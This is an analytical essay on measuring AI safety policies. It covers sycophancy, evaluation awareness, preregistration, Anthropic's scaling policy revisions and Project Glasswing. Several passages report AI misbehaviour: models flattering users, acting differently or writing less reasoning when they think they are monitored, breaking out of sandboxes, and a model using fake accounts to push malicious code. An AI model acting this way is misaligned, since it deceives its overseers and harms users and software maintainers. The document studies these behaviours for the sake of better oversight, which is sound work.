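A larger A/B test would not have helped, because it would only have measured users' approval more precisely. OpenAI had also trained the model partly to earn a thumbs-up, and then used thumbs-up data, among other things, to decide whether the training had worked. Willison (2025) quotes the company's first explanation, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Someone who enjoys being flattered today may make a bad decision next month, and a short test of satisfaction can't detect that.

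OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process and to let problems with honesty, reliability or personality block a launch, even when the only evidence is a proxy measurement or a tester's judgement. It also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing, to improve its offline evaluations and A/B tests, and to let some volunteers try certain models before release. It had not announced the April update in advance because it expected the changes to be subtle. It said it would now explain even small updates and their known limitations.

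Letting human judgement stop a launch is a sensible response, but its value depends on how often the testers are right. The account doesn't include how often they had felt uneasy about earlier updates that turned out to be fine. If they feel uneasy about every update, their unease about this one was not much of a warning. OpenAI could measure how often they are right by having them record a verdict before each launch and later comparing it with what happened.

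### Models that suspect a test

OpenAI missed sycophancy because it wasn't measuring it. But even a well-chosen measure can mislead if the model behaves differently when it thinks it is being measured. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several properties that help people catch misbehaving models are weakening. The technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than AISI had expected.

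In 96% of runs of one test before its release, Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading its thoughts. Both findings appear in 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's work. The report also says that OpenAI's agents wrote down noticeably less of their reasoning when told they were being monitored.

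A little arithmetic shows how far this could distort a result. If a model suspects a test in a share s of runs, then:

measured rate = s × (rate when suspicious) + (1 − s) × (rate when unsuspecting)

Suppose the model suspects a test in 96% of runs (s = 96%) and breaks out of its sandbox in 3.1% of all runs. These two figures come from different tests of Mythos 5.2, so the result is only an illustration. If suspicion makes no difference, the breakout rate is 3.1% in both kinds of run. But if the model breaks out in only 2% of the runs where it suspects a test, it must break out in about 30% of the others for the overall rate to be 3.1%. An evaluator who wanted 300 runs without suspicion would need about 7,500 runs in total. This may overstate the problem, since a model that considers whether it is in a test doesn't necessarily conclude that it is, or act on that conclusion.

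Evaluators need to know how much a model's suspicion that it is being tested changes its behaviour, but they mostly have figures for how common that suspicion is. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, makes this criticism of Anthropic's report on Mythos 5.2. Using tools that partly reveal a model's internal states, Anthropic judged that awareness of being tested had shaped a real choice in 43% of the transcripts it audited, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. But the company gave little or no estimate of how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or whether the change was for better or worse. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published that August, had already listed as a limitation that such awareness might be more common than the company believes.

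The missing estimate matters for judging whether safety training works. Newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 when researchers investigated the attack on the software project. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the newer models were better trained or realised they were being evaluated. The improvement is evidence for Anthropic's methods if it came from training, but it might disappear outside the laboratory if it came from the models' awareness of being evaluated.

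Bad behaviour in a test is easier to interpret than good behaviour. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) re-created the incident in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated people. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers recommend that evaluators treat such behaviour as important evidence even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. An evaluator who follows this advice should give more weight to a failed test than to a passed one, at least for models that often suspect a test.

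A company can measure fairly directly how much a model's behavior changes when a scenario looks like a test. It can write two versions of each scenario, one with obvious signs of a test and one built from records of real work, and assign them at random. If the model behaves much better in the obvious version, its other test scores probably overstate how safely it behaves in real use. Similar results are mildly reassuring, although the model may have identified both versions as tests.

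### Counting what a safeguard costs

A policy that stops an agent from doing anything will score perfectly on every measure of harm. Evaluations therefore need to measure a policy's drawbacks and side effects as well as its benefits, and the two kinds of measure are easy to confuse.

Anthropic sells the same model in two forms, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* explains that Fable has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology and is open to everyone, while organisations have to apply for Mythos. Pogorelec reports that in early testing, Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than the previous version, with blocks down about 60% in cybersecurity and 40% in biology. Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before.

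The number of blocks can't show whether that is true. Suppose the old filter blocked 1,000 requests a day, of which 900 were harmless and 100 dangerous. After a 55% cut, the new filter blocks 450. Those might be all 100 dangerous requests and 350 harmless ones, or they might be 450 harmless requests and no dangerous ones. To distinguish these cases, the company could run both filters on a fixed set of dangerous requests and a fixed set of harmless ones, and publish both error rates.

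Safety policies often have side effects that the company isn't measuring. Blocked users may take their requests to a less careful rival. Engineers who have to wait for approval may save up their changes and submit them in large batches that are harder to check. Warnings can lead people to trust an agent more, as in the office experiment by Li and colleagues. A company can't measure everything, but it can ask the people subject to a policy how they would get round it, and then count how often those workarounds occur.

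How much safety a policy has to provide also depends on its costs. In the earlier example with a 20% chance of danger, restriction was the right choice only because it cost less than the expected loss of 20 from release. If restriction had cost 25, the company should have released the model, and even a precise measure of danger would not have shown that restricting it was a mistake.

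## Writing down the criteria before the results arrive

A company that measures both the harm a safeguard prevents and the work it disrupts will have many numbers, and some will look good by chance. Suppose it tracks ten unrelated measures of a safeguard that does nothing. If each measure has a 5% chance of showing a statistically significant change by luck, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. With 20 measures, it is 64%. P-hacking is adjusting the analysis, or selecting among results, until something reaches significance, and people can do it without lying or even noticing.

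Thresholds can shift in the same way. If incidents fall by 12%, a manager who likes the safeguard may remember the target as 10%, while one who finds it annoying may remember it as 20%. Neither can prove the other wrong unless someone wrote the target down beforehand.

### Four kinds of written commitment

Suppose a company wants to try a monitor that watches its AI agents and can stop them mid-task. It could commit itself in advance in four ways.

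| Commitment | What it fixes | Example for the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Preregistration | The question, measures and design, with a date | "From 1 March to 30 April we will apply the monitor to a random half of our agents' tasks and compare unauthorised actions per 1,000 tasks." |
| Pre-analysis plan | How the company will analyse the data | "We will count an action as unauthorised if two reviewers who don't know which tasks had the monitor agree that it was, exclude tasks that a user cancelled before the agent began, and test the difference at the 5% level." |
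| Decision rule | What the company will do with each result | "We will extend the monitor to all tasks if it cuts the rate by at least 30%, remove it if the cut is below 10%, and otherwise repeat the trial once." |
| If-then commitment | What the company will do if a danger appears | "If an agent gets out of our test sandbox in more than 5% of attempts, we will give no agent access to customer data until the monitor covers every task." |

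A preregistration can be very short, but a pre-analysis plan takes more work because it can specify variables, data cleaning and the exact statistical model (Olken 2015, *Promises and Perils of Pre-Analysis Plans*). Researchers write the plan before they analyse the data and usually register it on a third party's website, according to *10 Things to Know About Pre-Analysis Plans*, a guide from EGAP, a network of political scientists.

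Decision rules and if-then commitments both link an event to an action, but a decision rule depends on how well the safeguard works, and an if-then commitment depends on how dangerous the model is. A company can keep an if-then commitment by switching on a monitor when it promised to, and never find out whether the monitor works.

### Heart trials before and after registration

American heart research provides evidence that registration changes results. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) reviewed 55 large randomised trials of drugs and dietary supplements funded by the National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, none had registered its outcomes before publication, and 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the main outcome. The other 25 were published in 2000 or later, after being registered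 on the public database ClinicalTrials.gov, and only 2 (8%) found a significant benefit.

Twelve of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on some other heart-related measure. If their investigators had been free to choose the main outcome after seeing the results, 12 to 14 of the 25 could have reported a success. That is 48% to 56%, very close to the rate before 2000.

The study can't prove that registration caused the drop, because it compares results before and after a date when registration began for all the trials at about the same time. Kaplan and Irvin checked several other explanations. About the same share of trials used a placebo in both periods, so the later drugs were not compared with other treatments more often. Industry support was very common after 2000, but it should have made positive results more likely. A shortage of good new drugs is harder to rule out, because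 approvals of heart drugs had been declining since about 1998.

### Detailed plans and vague ones

Economists also register trials, but their main registry makes pre-analysis plans optional. In *Do Pre-registration and Pre-analysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?*, Brodeur, Cook and colleagues (2024) could therefore study registration and planning separately. They gathered 15,992 test statistics from 314 articles reporting randomised trials in 15 leading journals between 2018 and 2021. Only 83 of the articles reported preregistered trials, even though the study counted any registration made before the trial ended. Of those, 44 had a pre-analysis plan and 39 did not.

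If authors nudge their analyses towards significance, or journals prefer significant results, more results should narrowly pass the usual 5% significance cutoff than narrowly miss it. Brodeur and colleagues tested for this imbalance in several ways. On average, articles on preregistered studies did no better than other articles, but articles with a pre-analysis plan showed less evidence of p-hacking and publication bias, at least around the 5% cutoff.

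This study wasn't randomised either, and careful researchers may be more likely to write plans. Brodeur and colleagues warn that the association might disappear if journals made plans compulsory. They also cite an unpublished study by Fang and Humphreys that compared medical journals before and after they began to require registration and found no effect on results near the significance cutoffs. That is some evidence against Kaplan and Irvin's explanation, although it concerns a different set of trials.

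Some plans are too vague to restrict the researchers who write them. Ofosu and Posner (2023), in *Pre-Analysis Plans*, examined 195 plans registered between 2011 and 2016 to see whether they were clear, precise and comprehensive enough to achieve their goals. They also compared 93 of the plans with the papers that followed. BITSS's *Pre-Analysis Plans*, a summary from a research transparency group, reports that the plans varied significantly in how far they achieved their goals. Brodeur and colleagues conclude from the study that plans were generally not comprehensive enough.

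Even a detailed plan does little if nobody compares it with the final report. Brodeur and colleagues describe a check of survey experiments whose original questionnaires were on file. About 40% of the studies left out at least one experimental condition, and about 70% left out at least one measured outcome.

These studies moderately support detailed plans but give little support to registration alone. An AI company that announces a study of its monitor's "effect on misuse" has hardly limited itself. To do so, it would have to say which actions count as misuse, who will judge them, which tasks it will exclude and what it will do if the result is close. OpenAI's August 2019 statement that malicious use could change its plans for GPT-2 included none of these details.

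### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's frontier safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, is a hard case because the company wrote down so much in advance. The first version, which took effect in September 2023, defined levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards each level required. For example, if a model could help people create dangerous weapons, Anthropic would need stricter protection against misuse and theft of the model's weights. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. In May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* still described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" potentially catastrophic models without such safeguards.

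Anthropic (2026) keeps a public log of its revisions, with dates and usually with reasons.

| Version | Date | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 2023 | Set capability levels, required safeguards and the commitment to pause |
| 2.0 | October 2024 | Extended the interval between tests from three months to six and made the policy more flexible |
| 2.1 | March 2025 | Added a threshold for helping state weapons programmes and split the threshold for AI research in two |
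| 2.2 | May 2025 | Excluded more kinds of insider from the threats that level 3 security had to stop |
| 3.0 | February 2026 | Replaced unilateral commitments with company plans and separate recommendations for the industry |
| 3.1 to 3.3 | April to May 2026 | Clarified the AI research threshold and revised the one for novel chemical and biological weapons |

When Anthropic released version 2.0 of its policy, it reviewed how well it had kept its own rules. It had finished one round of tests three days late and replaced some of the specified test tasks without updating the policy. Some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. In one area, the tests had not been designed to establish the required safety margin, which was meant to allow for a sixfold increase in scale. Anthropic judged that none of this had made its models meaningfully less safe, which seems plausible.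 It said it had extended the testing interval because rushed tests were worse. That reason is sensible, but extending a deadline after missing it can also let a company stay compliant without testing any faster.

In version 2.2, Anthropic narrowed its level 3 security standard in the same month that it first put the level 3 safeguards into effect. It may have been right that protection against sophisticated insiders belonged at a higher level, but outsiders can't easily tell whether the company changed the standard because the standard was wrong or because the company was about to have to meet it.

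Anthropic has also made if-then commitments that were simple to check. When it launched Claude Opus 4.5, it promised to write a sabotage risk report for every later frontier model that was clearly more capable. It wrote one for Claude Opus 4.6 and published a version in February 2026. Deciding whether a model was clearly more capable still took some judgement, but anyone could see whether the report had appeared.

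### What Anthropic thought had worked

Two weeks after that report, Anthropic replaced the whole policy. With version 3.0, it published an assessment that listed failures as well as successes (Anthropic, 2026). Among the successes, it said the policy had pushed it to build better filters to block help with chemical and biological weapons, and that the level 3 safeguards had proved feasible. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar frameworks within months. Governments in California, New York and the EU had since begun to require frameworks of this general kind.

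Anthropic had also hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade other companies and governments that a danger was real. This mostly didn't happen, partly because the thresholds were much more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing them didn't establish that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial didn't settle the matter either, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. In what it called this "zone of ambiguity", Anthropic applied the safeguards as a precaution, but it had a weak case for asking anyone else to do the same.

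The company also said it rewrote the policy because politics had turned away from safety and towards competitiveness, and because some of the higher safeguards might be impossible for one company to achieve. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, adds that if a careful developer paused while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic now lists what it plans to do regardless of its rivals separately from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It says it "cannot commit to following" the industry recommendations "unilaterally", though it has made some commitments that apply if it is confident that competitors are doing the same.

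The argument is partly reasonable, because a pause by one company could well make little difference to the total risk, or increase it. But Anthropic says the situation it describes "has not yet arisen", so it dropped the commitment because of a forecast and not because a pause had gone badly. It also says it recognised from the start that it would probably be unable to provide some of the later safeguards alone. It could have included that doubt in the original promise as a condition.

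In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz expects any leading lab to change a threshold, or find a way around it, if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless. He accepts that good evidence can justify looser rules, but wants labs to need much stronger grounds for changing them when a decision is pending. He says companies should honour a threshold even when they think a case shouldn't count, because "that is what commitments are for". He also thinks Anthropic and OpenAI have mostly made good release decisions so far, so his complaint is about how reliable the written rules are.

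### No test for the policy itself

The Responsible Scaling Policy had many criteria for judging models, but Anthropic's February 2026 assessment doesn't cite any measure, target or date that the company set in 2023 for judging the policy itself. The assessment compares events with a rough description of a "theory of change", meaning how the policy was supposed to help. Readers therefore have to trust the company to remember its hopes accurately and to choose fairly which ones to grade.

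The assessment is fairly candid, and a company trying to flatter itself would probably not have mentioned the ambiguous thresholds. But without a decision rule, nobody outside the company could have predicted which disappointments would end the commitment to pause. The adoption of similar frameworks by two rivals might have been a reason to keep it, and so might the lack of government action, since voluntary promises matter more when there are no laws.

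In 2023 Anthropic could have written something like, "If fewer than three other leading developers have promised by September 2025 to pause on similar terms, we will publish a decision on whether to keep our own promise, with reasons." It could also have committed to redesigning a threshold if two rounds of testing in a row failed to show whether a model had crossed it. Making these commitments would not have required the company to predict how AI would develop. Rivals and governments would then have known how conditional the promise to pause was and what they could do to preserve it.

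### An acceleration of 1.97

The same ambiguity appears in a 2026 threshold, even though it looks precise. Under version 3.4, one way for Anthropic to reach its threshold for automated AI research is to "observe or expect" AI capabilities improving at twice the baseline rate, with automation plausibly a major reason. Doubling the rate means making two years of ordinary progress in one. Effective scale combines the effects of more computing power and better algorithms. If it typically grew ninefold in a year, it would grow 81-fold at the doubled rate.

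In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic said that progress had accelerated by less than a factor of two. After reading the private version, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private report's figures. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations still leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed the threshold by then. According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative to readers than "less than two".

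Cotra (2026) read METR's public findings alongside the policy and concluded in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic appeared to have crossed the threshold. Cotra works at METR but had not worked on the assessment or seen the unredacted report. Four days later, on 10 November, Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it had met the threshold. Zinner explains that Anthropic based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed from current models.

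Including expectations in the threshold makes sense for a precaution, because by the time faster progress shows up in test results, the research behind it is already done. But it also makes the threshold harder for outsiders to check. The filing didn't say which future models Anthropic meant or how much acceleration it expected from them.

No test could reliably separate 1.97 from 2, so the policy needed a rule for close cases. Anthropic could have promised to treat the threshold as crossed once its staff, or an outside panel, put the chance of a crossing above 25%. People would still have disagreed about the probability, but a company that called a crossing "plausible" would have had to say whether it meant 10% or 40%.

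It is also unclear what meeting the threshold changes. Anthropic's plans at this level include ambitious security research, comprehensive logs of its AI development, and systematic tests of its models' behaviour. Many of these were already goals in its published safety roadmap. The policy lets Anthropic pause whenever it sees fit, but outsiders could not have predicted from the threshold that it would delay pretraining later that month.

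### Recording forecasts

A company can learn more from a trial if the people involved first write down what they expect. Recorded forecasts made the two trials of AI assistance described earlier much more informative, because the developers in METR's trial and the biology specialists had both expected AI to help far more than it did. Without those forecasts, many readers would probably have said they had known the results all along.

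Forecasts also make it possible to measure learning as a change in belief. Suppose the head of security thinks there is a 60% chance that the new monitor works. The company's trial has an 80% chance of a positive result if the monitor works, and a 5% chance if it doesn't. Bayes' rule gives the belief that the head of security should hold after a positive result:

(0.6 × 0.8) / (0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.05) = 0.96

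After a negative result, the same calculation gives 24%. A smaller trial might have only a 20% chance of detecting a monitor that works.

| Trial | Belief before | After a positive result | After a negative result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% chance of detecting a monitor that works | 60% | 96% | 24% |
| 20% chance of detecting a monitor that works | 60% | 86% | 56% |

The smaller trial will come out negative 86% of the time, and a negative result should lower the head of security's confidence by only 4 percentage points. The company can do this calculation before it spends any money, and may decide to run a larger trial or none at all.

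The company should collect forecasts from people who dislike the monitor as well as from those who built it. If the builders expect a 30% fall in unauthorised actions and the sceptics expect no fall, the trial can change somebody's mind. If the sceptics expect a 25% fall, the two groups don't disagree about anything the trial can measure. They may really be arguing over whether the monitor slows people down too much, in which case the company should measure that.

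Each person should also say beforehand how likely a positive result would be if they were wrong. Otherwise a builder who was 90% confident can decide after a negative result that the trial was never much of a test. A simple way to score forecasts is to square the gap between the stated probability and the outcome, counting success as 1 and failure as 0, so lower scores are better. If the monitor fails, a forecast of 90% scores 0.81 and a forecast of 30% scores 0.09. A single score means little, but after a few dozen trials the company would know whose forecasts to trust.

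Anthropic has come fairly close to this with its safety roadmap, a list of non-binding goals that it promises to grade in public. In February 2026 it set a goal of finding more ways round its filters on chemical and biological weapons than all the outsiders in its bug bounty, a scheme that pays people to report flaws. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* preserves the original wording, with a target date of 1 January 2027, how the company would assess the result, and its "moderate confidence" of success. Anthropic then built an automated system, compared it with bug bounties run between April and September, and reported that it had met the goal in October.

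Readers can compare the promise with the result, which they couldn't do for the 2023 policy as a whole. The forecast would have been more useful as a number, since "moderate confidence" is consistent with both success and failure. Anthropic also kept for itself the decision about whether its findings were "more substantial in aggregate" than the outsiders' findings. A count of serious flaws, weighted by a severity scale set in February, would have left less room for argument.

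### When a plan goes out of date

A common objection is that AI changes too fast for plans like these. Halfway through an eight-week trial, the company may replace the model it was testing, or engineers may refuse to send urgent work through the monitor. Medical and economic trials have similar problems. Brodeur and colleagues mention participants who drop out, low take-up, and insights researchers gain only while running the trial. They also note that detailed plans take time, which is harder on people with fewer resources.

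The company should allow amendments to its criteria, with a date and a reason for each. For the monitor, an amendment might read: "12 April. A new model replaced the old one on 10 April, so we will analyse the tasks before and after that date separately. We have not yet seen results for either group." The last sentence matters most, because a change that the company makes before seeing results can't be an attempt to improve them. If it has already seen some results, it can still make the change, but it should report the original analysis next to the new one.

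Anthropic's log is a good model for recording policy revisions. It links to earlier versions of the policy and, for most revisions, to a marked-up copy that shows what changed (Anthropic, 2026). Anyone who doubts the company's description of a change as minor can read the old and new wording.

A company that dates and explains its changes can still loosen a rule just before it applies. For if-then commitments, a company could have stricter rules take effect at once but not apply looser ones to any model already in training. Anthropic could then have narrowed its security standard in May 2025, but it would still have had to meet the old one for the models it was about to release. This would sometimes force a company to follow a rule it had good reason to think was wrong. An emergency exception could deal with the worst cases, as long as the company had to announce each use.

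### Keeping a plan secret

Some plans would be harmful to publish. A description of what the monitor looks for would help an attacker evade it, and engineers who know which week the company will test them may behave better than usual. A plan can also contain forecasts that competitors would like to see.

A company can prove that it wrote a plan before a trial, while keeping the plan secret, by publishing the plan's cryptographic hash beforehand. A hash is a short string of characters that a standard program computes from a file. Changing one comma in the plan produces a completely different string, and nobody can feasibly reconstruct the plan from the string. After the trial, the company releases the plan, and anyone can check that its hash matches the published one. If the plan is short enough to guess, such as a single threshold, the company should add a long random number to the file before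 hashing it. Otherwise a competitor could hash every likely threshold until one matched.

A company can still register hashes of ten different plans and reveal only the one that fits the results. A date on a plan also doesn't prove that its writers hadn't already looked at the data. Brodeur and colleagues could not prove that they had posted the plan for their own study of preregistration before running any analysis, so they asked readers to treat their work as exploratory.

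Both problems are easier to solve if the company files its plans with an outside party. That party can number the plans, keep all of them, and later report how many there were. It can also withhold the data showing which tasks had the monitor until it has the final plan.

METR's work with Anthropic suggests that companies might accept such an arrangement. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and METR could disclose that there were redactions and whether any findings depended on the redacted material. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could speed up other developers. Zinner notes that the removed material included forecasts for future models, and Anthropic's announcement five days later rested partly on what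 it expected from such models. If Anthropic had given METR its method for calculating acceleration before it had the figures, METR could have told the public whether the company had followed that method, without revealing the figures.

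## Review dates, expiry and stopping rules

A company that has written down its criteria still has to decide when to apply them. Suppose it bars its AI agents from the open internet while it tests a safer way of connecting them. It could use any of four provisions to set when the criteria apply.

| Provision | Example | What happens if nobody acts |
|---|---|---|
| Review date | "By 30 June we will publish the results and decide whether to keep the ban." | The ban continues. |
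| Sunset clause | "The ban ends on 30 June unless the board renews it." | The ban ends. |
| Stopping rule | "We will end the ban early if it delays more than a fifth of urgent security fixes." | The ban runs to its planned date. |
| Restart condition | "Agents may go online again after 1,000 test tasks in the new sandbox without a breakout." | The ban continues. |

The default in the last column determines who has to produce evidence. If the ban continues by default, the people who want agents back online have to show that its drawbacks outweigh its benefits, and if it ends by default, its supporters have to show the opposite. The default matters most when the evidence is weak. Suppose a trial has a 40% chance of detecting the effect of a ban that works, and the board will renew the ban only after a statistically significant result. It will then drop a working ban 60% of the time.

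The burden of proof should fall on the side whose mistake would be harder to undo. Permission to give a risky model to more people should usually expire unless someone renews it. A cheap precaution against a catastrophe should usually continue, because there may never be enough incidents during a trial to prove its value. A precaution that continues by default still needs a review date, or the company may keep paying for it long after the danger has passed.

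### Approval first, evidence later

American drug regulation shows what can happen when permission continues by default. Since 1992 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has granted "accelerated approval" to some drugs for serious illnesses based on a proxy outcome, such as a shrinking tumour. The manufacturer must then run a trial to confirm that patients benefit.

Ian Liu, Aaron Kesselheim and Edward Cliff reported in JAMA in 2024 on 46 cancer drug uses that had received accelerated approval from the FDA between 2013 and 2017. After more than five years, confirmatory trials had shown longer survival or better quality of life for 20 of them (43%). The FDA had converted 29 to regular approval, so at least nine were converted without such evidence. Manufacturers had withdrawn ten, and the other seven had been neither converted nor withdrawn after a median of 6.3 years.

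In 2022 the inspector general of the US health department counted 104 accelerated approvals, for cancer and other diseases, with unfinished confirmatory trials. For 35 of them, at least one trial was past its planned completion date, and for four of those the delay was between five and nearly twelve years. Early adoption can be a "research killer" here too, because patients who can already get a drug have less reason to join a trial.

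An approval may last for years after a drug fails its confirmatory trial. The FDA gave accelerated approval to Makena, an injection meant to prevent premature birth, in 2011. The confirmatory trial found no benefit in 2019, but the manufacturer contested withdrawal and the drug stayed on the market until April 2023.

Congress changed the rules in December 2022. The FDA can now require a confirmatory trial to be under way before it approves the drug, must set the trial's conditions by the day of approval, and has a faster procedure for withdrawal. Manufacturers have to report progress about every six months. The power to require an early start is probably the most useful, because the trial can recruit patients before the drug is freely available. An AI company could likewise start studying a new model's effects before general release.

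Medicare, the US public insurer for older people, uses a different arrangement called coverage with evidence development. Under it, Medicare pays for a treatment only if patients take part in an approved study or their doctors send data to a registry. A forerunner of this arrangement worked well. In 1996 Medicare stopped paying for an operation that removes diseased lung tissue, except within a randomised trial. The results, published in 2003, showed which patients the operation helped, and Medicare limited coverage accordingly.

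In 2005 Medicare extended coverage of implanted defibrillators and required hospitals to send data to a registry. The registry had no comparison group and did not originally record whether the devices later fired. Medicare dropped the requirement in 2018. Under its 2014 guidance, such a requirement ended only when the agency reopened the coverage decision and removed it, so an uninformative study could continue indefinitely. In 2024 Medicare began asking for a schedule of milestones and a threshold for the main outcome, set in advance.

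### Do sunset clauses end anything?

A sunset clause ends a policy on a set date unless legislators renew it, which they often do. Between 1976 and the early 1980s, 36 American states adopted sunset laws for government agencies. Richard Kearney's 1990 survey in Public Administration Review found that about a third of those states had since repealed or suspended the laws, partly because the reviews took a great deal of time and closed few important agencies. Texas kept its system, which has changed many more agencies than it has closed. In several hundred reviews since the late 1970s, the state has abolished about 40 agencies and merged about 50 into others.

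Renewal can also make a temporary power permanent. The USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 set 16 surveillance provisions to expire at the end of 2005. Congress extended the deadline briefly and then made 14 of the provisions permanent.

A sunset clause can end a policy for reasons that have little to do with the evidence. The federal ban on assault weapons, passed in 1994, had a ten-year limit and required an official study. Christopher Koper's final evaluation in 2004 concluded that it was too early for a definitive verdict, partly because the law had left millions of older high-capacity magazines in circulation. Koper expected any effect on gun violence to be small, and perhaps too small to measure reliably. Congress let the ban lapse that September. Opponents did not need to win a vote, because the ban would expire unless supporters assembled a majority to renew it.

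An AI company's board is smaller than a legislature and can act faster, but it can renew a policy just as routinely. The company could allow one renewal based on the existing evidence but require new results for the next.

### Looking at the results too often

A review date also helps prevent a company from stopping a trial too early. If the company checks the results every week and stops at the first good one, each check adds to the risk that it will stop on a result due to chance. At the usual 5% significance level, a safeguard that does nothing has about a 14% chance of passing at least once in five evenly spaced checks, and 19% in ten. The figure for ten checks is lower than the 40% for ten unrelated measures because each check includes the data from the previous ones.

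Checking a trial's results repeatedly raises the chance of a false positive, so medical researchers plan a fixed number of early looks, called interim analyses, with stricter thresholds. A common version, which Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming proposed in 1979, requires very strong evidence at the first look and less at later ones, keeping the total chance of a false positive at 5%.

Suppose a company randomly applies a monitor to half its agents' tasks, with 500 tasks in each group every two weeks. Without the monitor, agents take unauthorised actions in 10% of tasks. The table shows the maximum number of incidents the monitored group can have for the company to declare success.

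| Week | Incidents without the monitor | Most incidents allowed with it, using 5% every time | Most allowed under the stricter plan | Significance threshold in the plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50 | 32 | 14 | 0.0005% |
| 4 | 100 | 75 | 60 | 0.13% |
| 6 | 150 | 119 | 109 | 0.84% |
| 8 | 200 | 164 | 158 | 2.3% |
| 10 | 250 | 209 | 208 | 4.1% |

The stricter plan makes little difference at the end, when the two limits differ by one incident. In week 2, it stops the company from declaring success over a fall from 50 to 32 that might not last.

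Trials that stop early because a treatment appears to work also tend to overstate its benefit. In a 2010 JAMA paper, Dirk Bassler and colleagues compared 91 such trials with 424 on the same questions that had not stopped early. The ratio of relative risks was 0.71, so if the other trials found that a treatment cut deaths by 20%, those that stopped early would typically have suggested a cut of about 43%.

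Extending a trial until it succeeds creates the same problem. If a company gets a disappointing result at its review date, adds a month and tests again, it should disclose the extra test and use a stricter threshold.

Stopping a trial for harm requires a different rule. In Medicare's lung surgery trial, 16% of one high-risk group died within 30 days of the operation, compared with none of the similar patients who received only medical treatment. The investigators stopped enrolling such patients in 2001, two years before the main results. They needed less certainty than they would have wanted before recommending the operation, since a mistaken stop would only have delayed an answer. An AI company should similarly stop a trial at once if, say, an agent obtains real customers' data, and investigate afterwards. It can restart the trial if the alarm was false, as long as it reports the interruption.

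### The 90-day report on Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that it would not make Claude Mythos Preview generally available, because the model was unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. It gave access to about 50 organisations that build or maintain important software, so that they could fix flaws in it first. Anthropic promised in *Project Glasswing* (2026) to report publicly within 90 days, by 6 July, on what it had learned and on the fixes and improvements it could disclose. It also promised practical recommendations for the security industry, but set no date for them.

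Anthropic published an initial update, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), on 22 May, the 45th day and well before the deadline. The partners had found more than 10,000 flaws that they rated high or critical in severity. Anthropic's own scan of open-source projects had produced 6,202 more candidates at those levels. Reviewers had checked 1,752 of these and confirmed that 1,094 were real and had high or critical severity. Anthropic had told maintainers about an estimated 530 serious flaws, and the maintainers had patched 75 of them.

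The update covered what Anthropic had learned and what people had fixed, so it reasonably counts as keeping the promise, but it gave little information for a review. Anthropic deferred much of the detail until users had installed the patches, which is normal practice because publishing a flaw helps attackers. The security expert Bruce Schneier thought the company was asking for too much trust. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026), he complained that almost none of the flaws had patches and that the withheld details made the figures hard to assess.

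Anthropic had also started a public ledger of open-source findings, which could have kept the account current. Garrity's *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (2026) reported in late July that Anthropic had not updated the ledger since May, although more than 150 findings had passed their disclosure deadline. Garrity works for VulnCheck, a company that sells information about software flaws. The first update came around the start of September. Garrity's *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026) reports that by then the ledger marked 202 of 26,153 findings as fixed, while Anthropic's dashboard showed 421. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports that by November the ledger listed 37,966 findings and marked only 217 as fixed.

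The proportion fixed is misleadingly low because it includes flaws that maintainers haven't been told about and so can't fix. In September the ledger listed about 2,300 findings that Anthropic had reported to maintainers and not withdrawn, and the 202 fixed flaws are nearly 9% of those. Some maintainers also patch flaws without announcing it. But slow fixing still matters, because the policy was meant to give defenders a head start.

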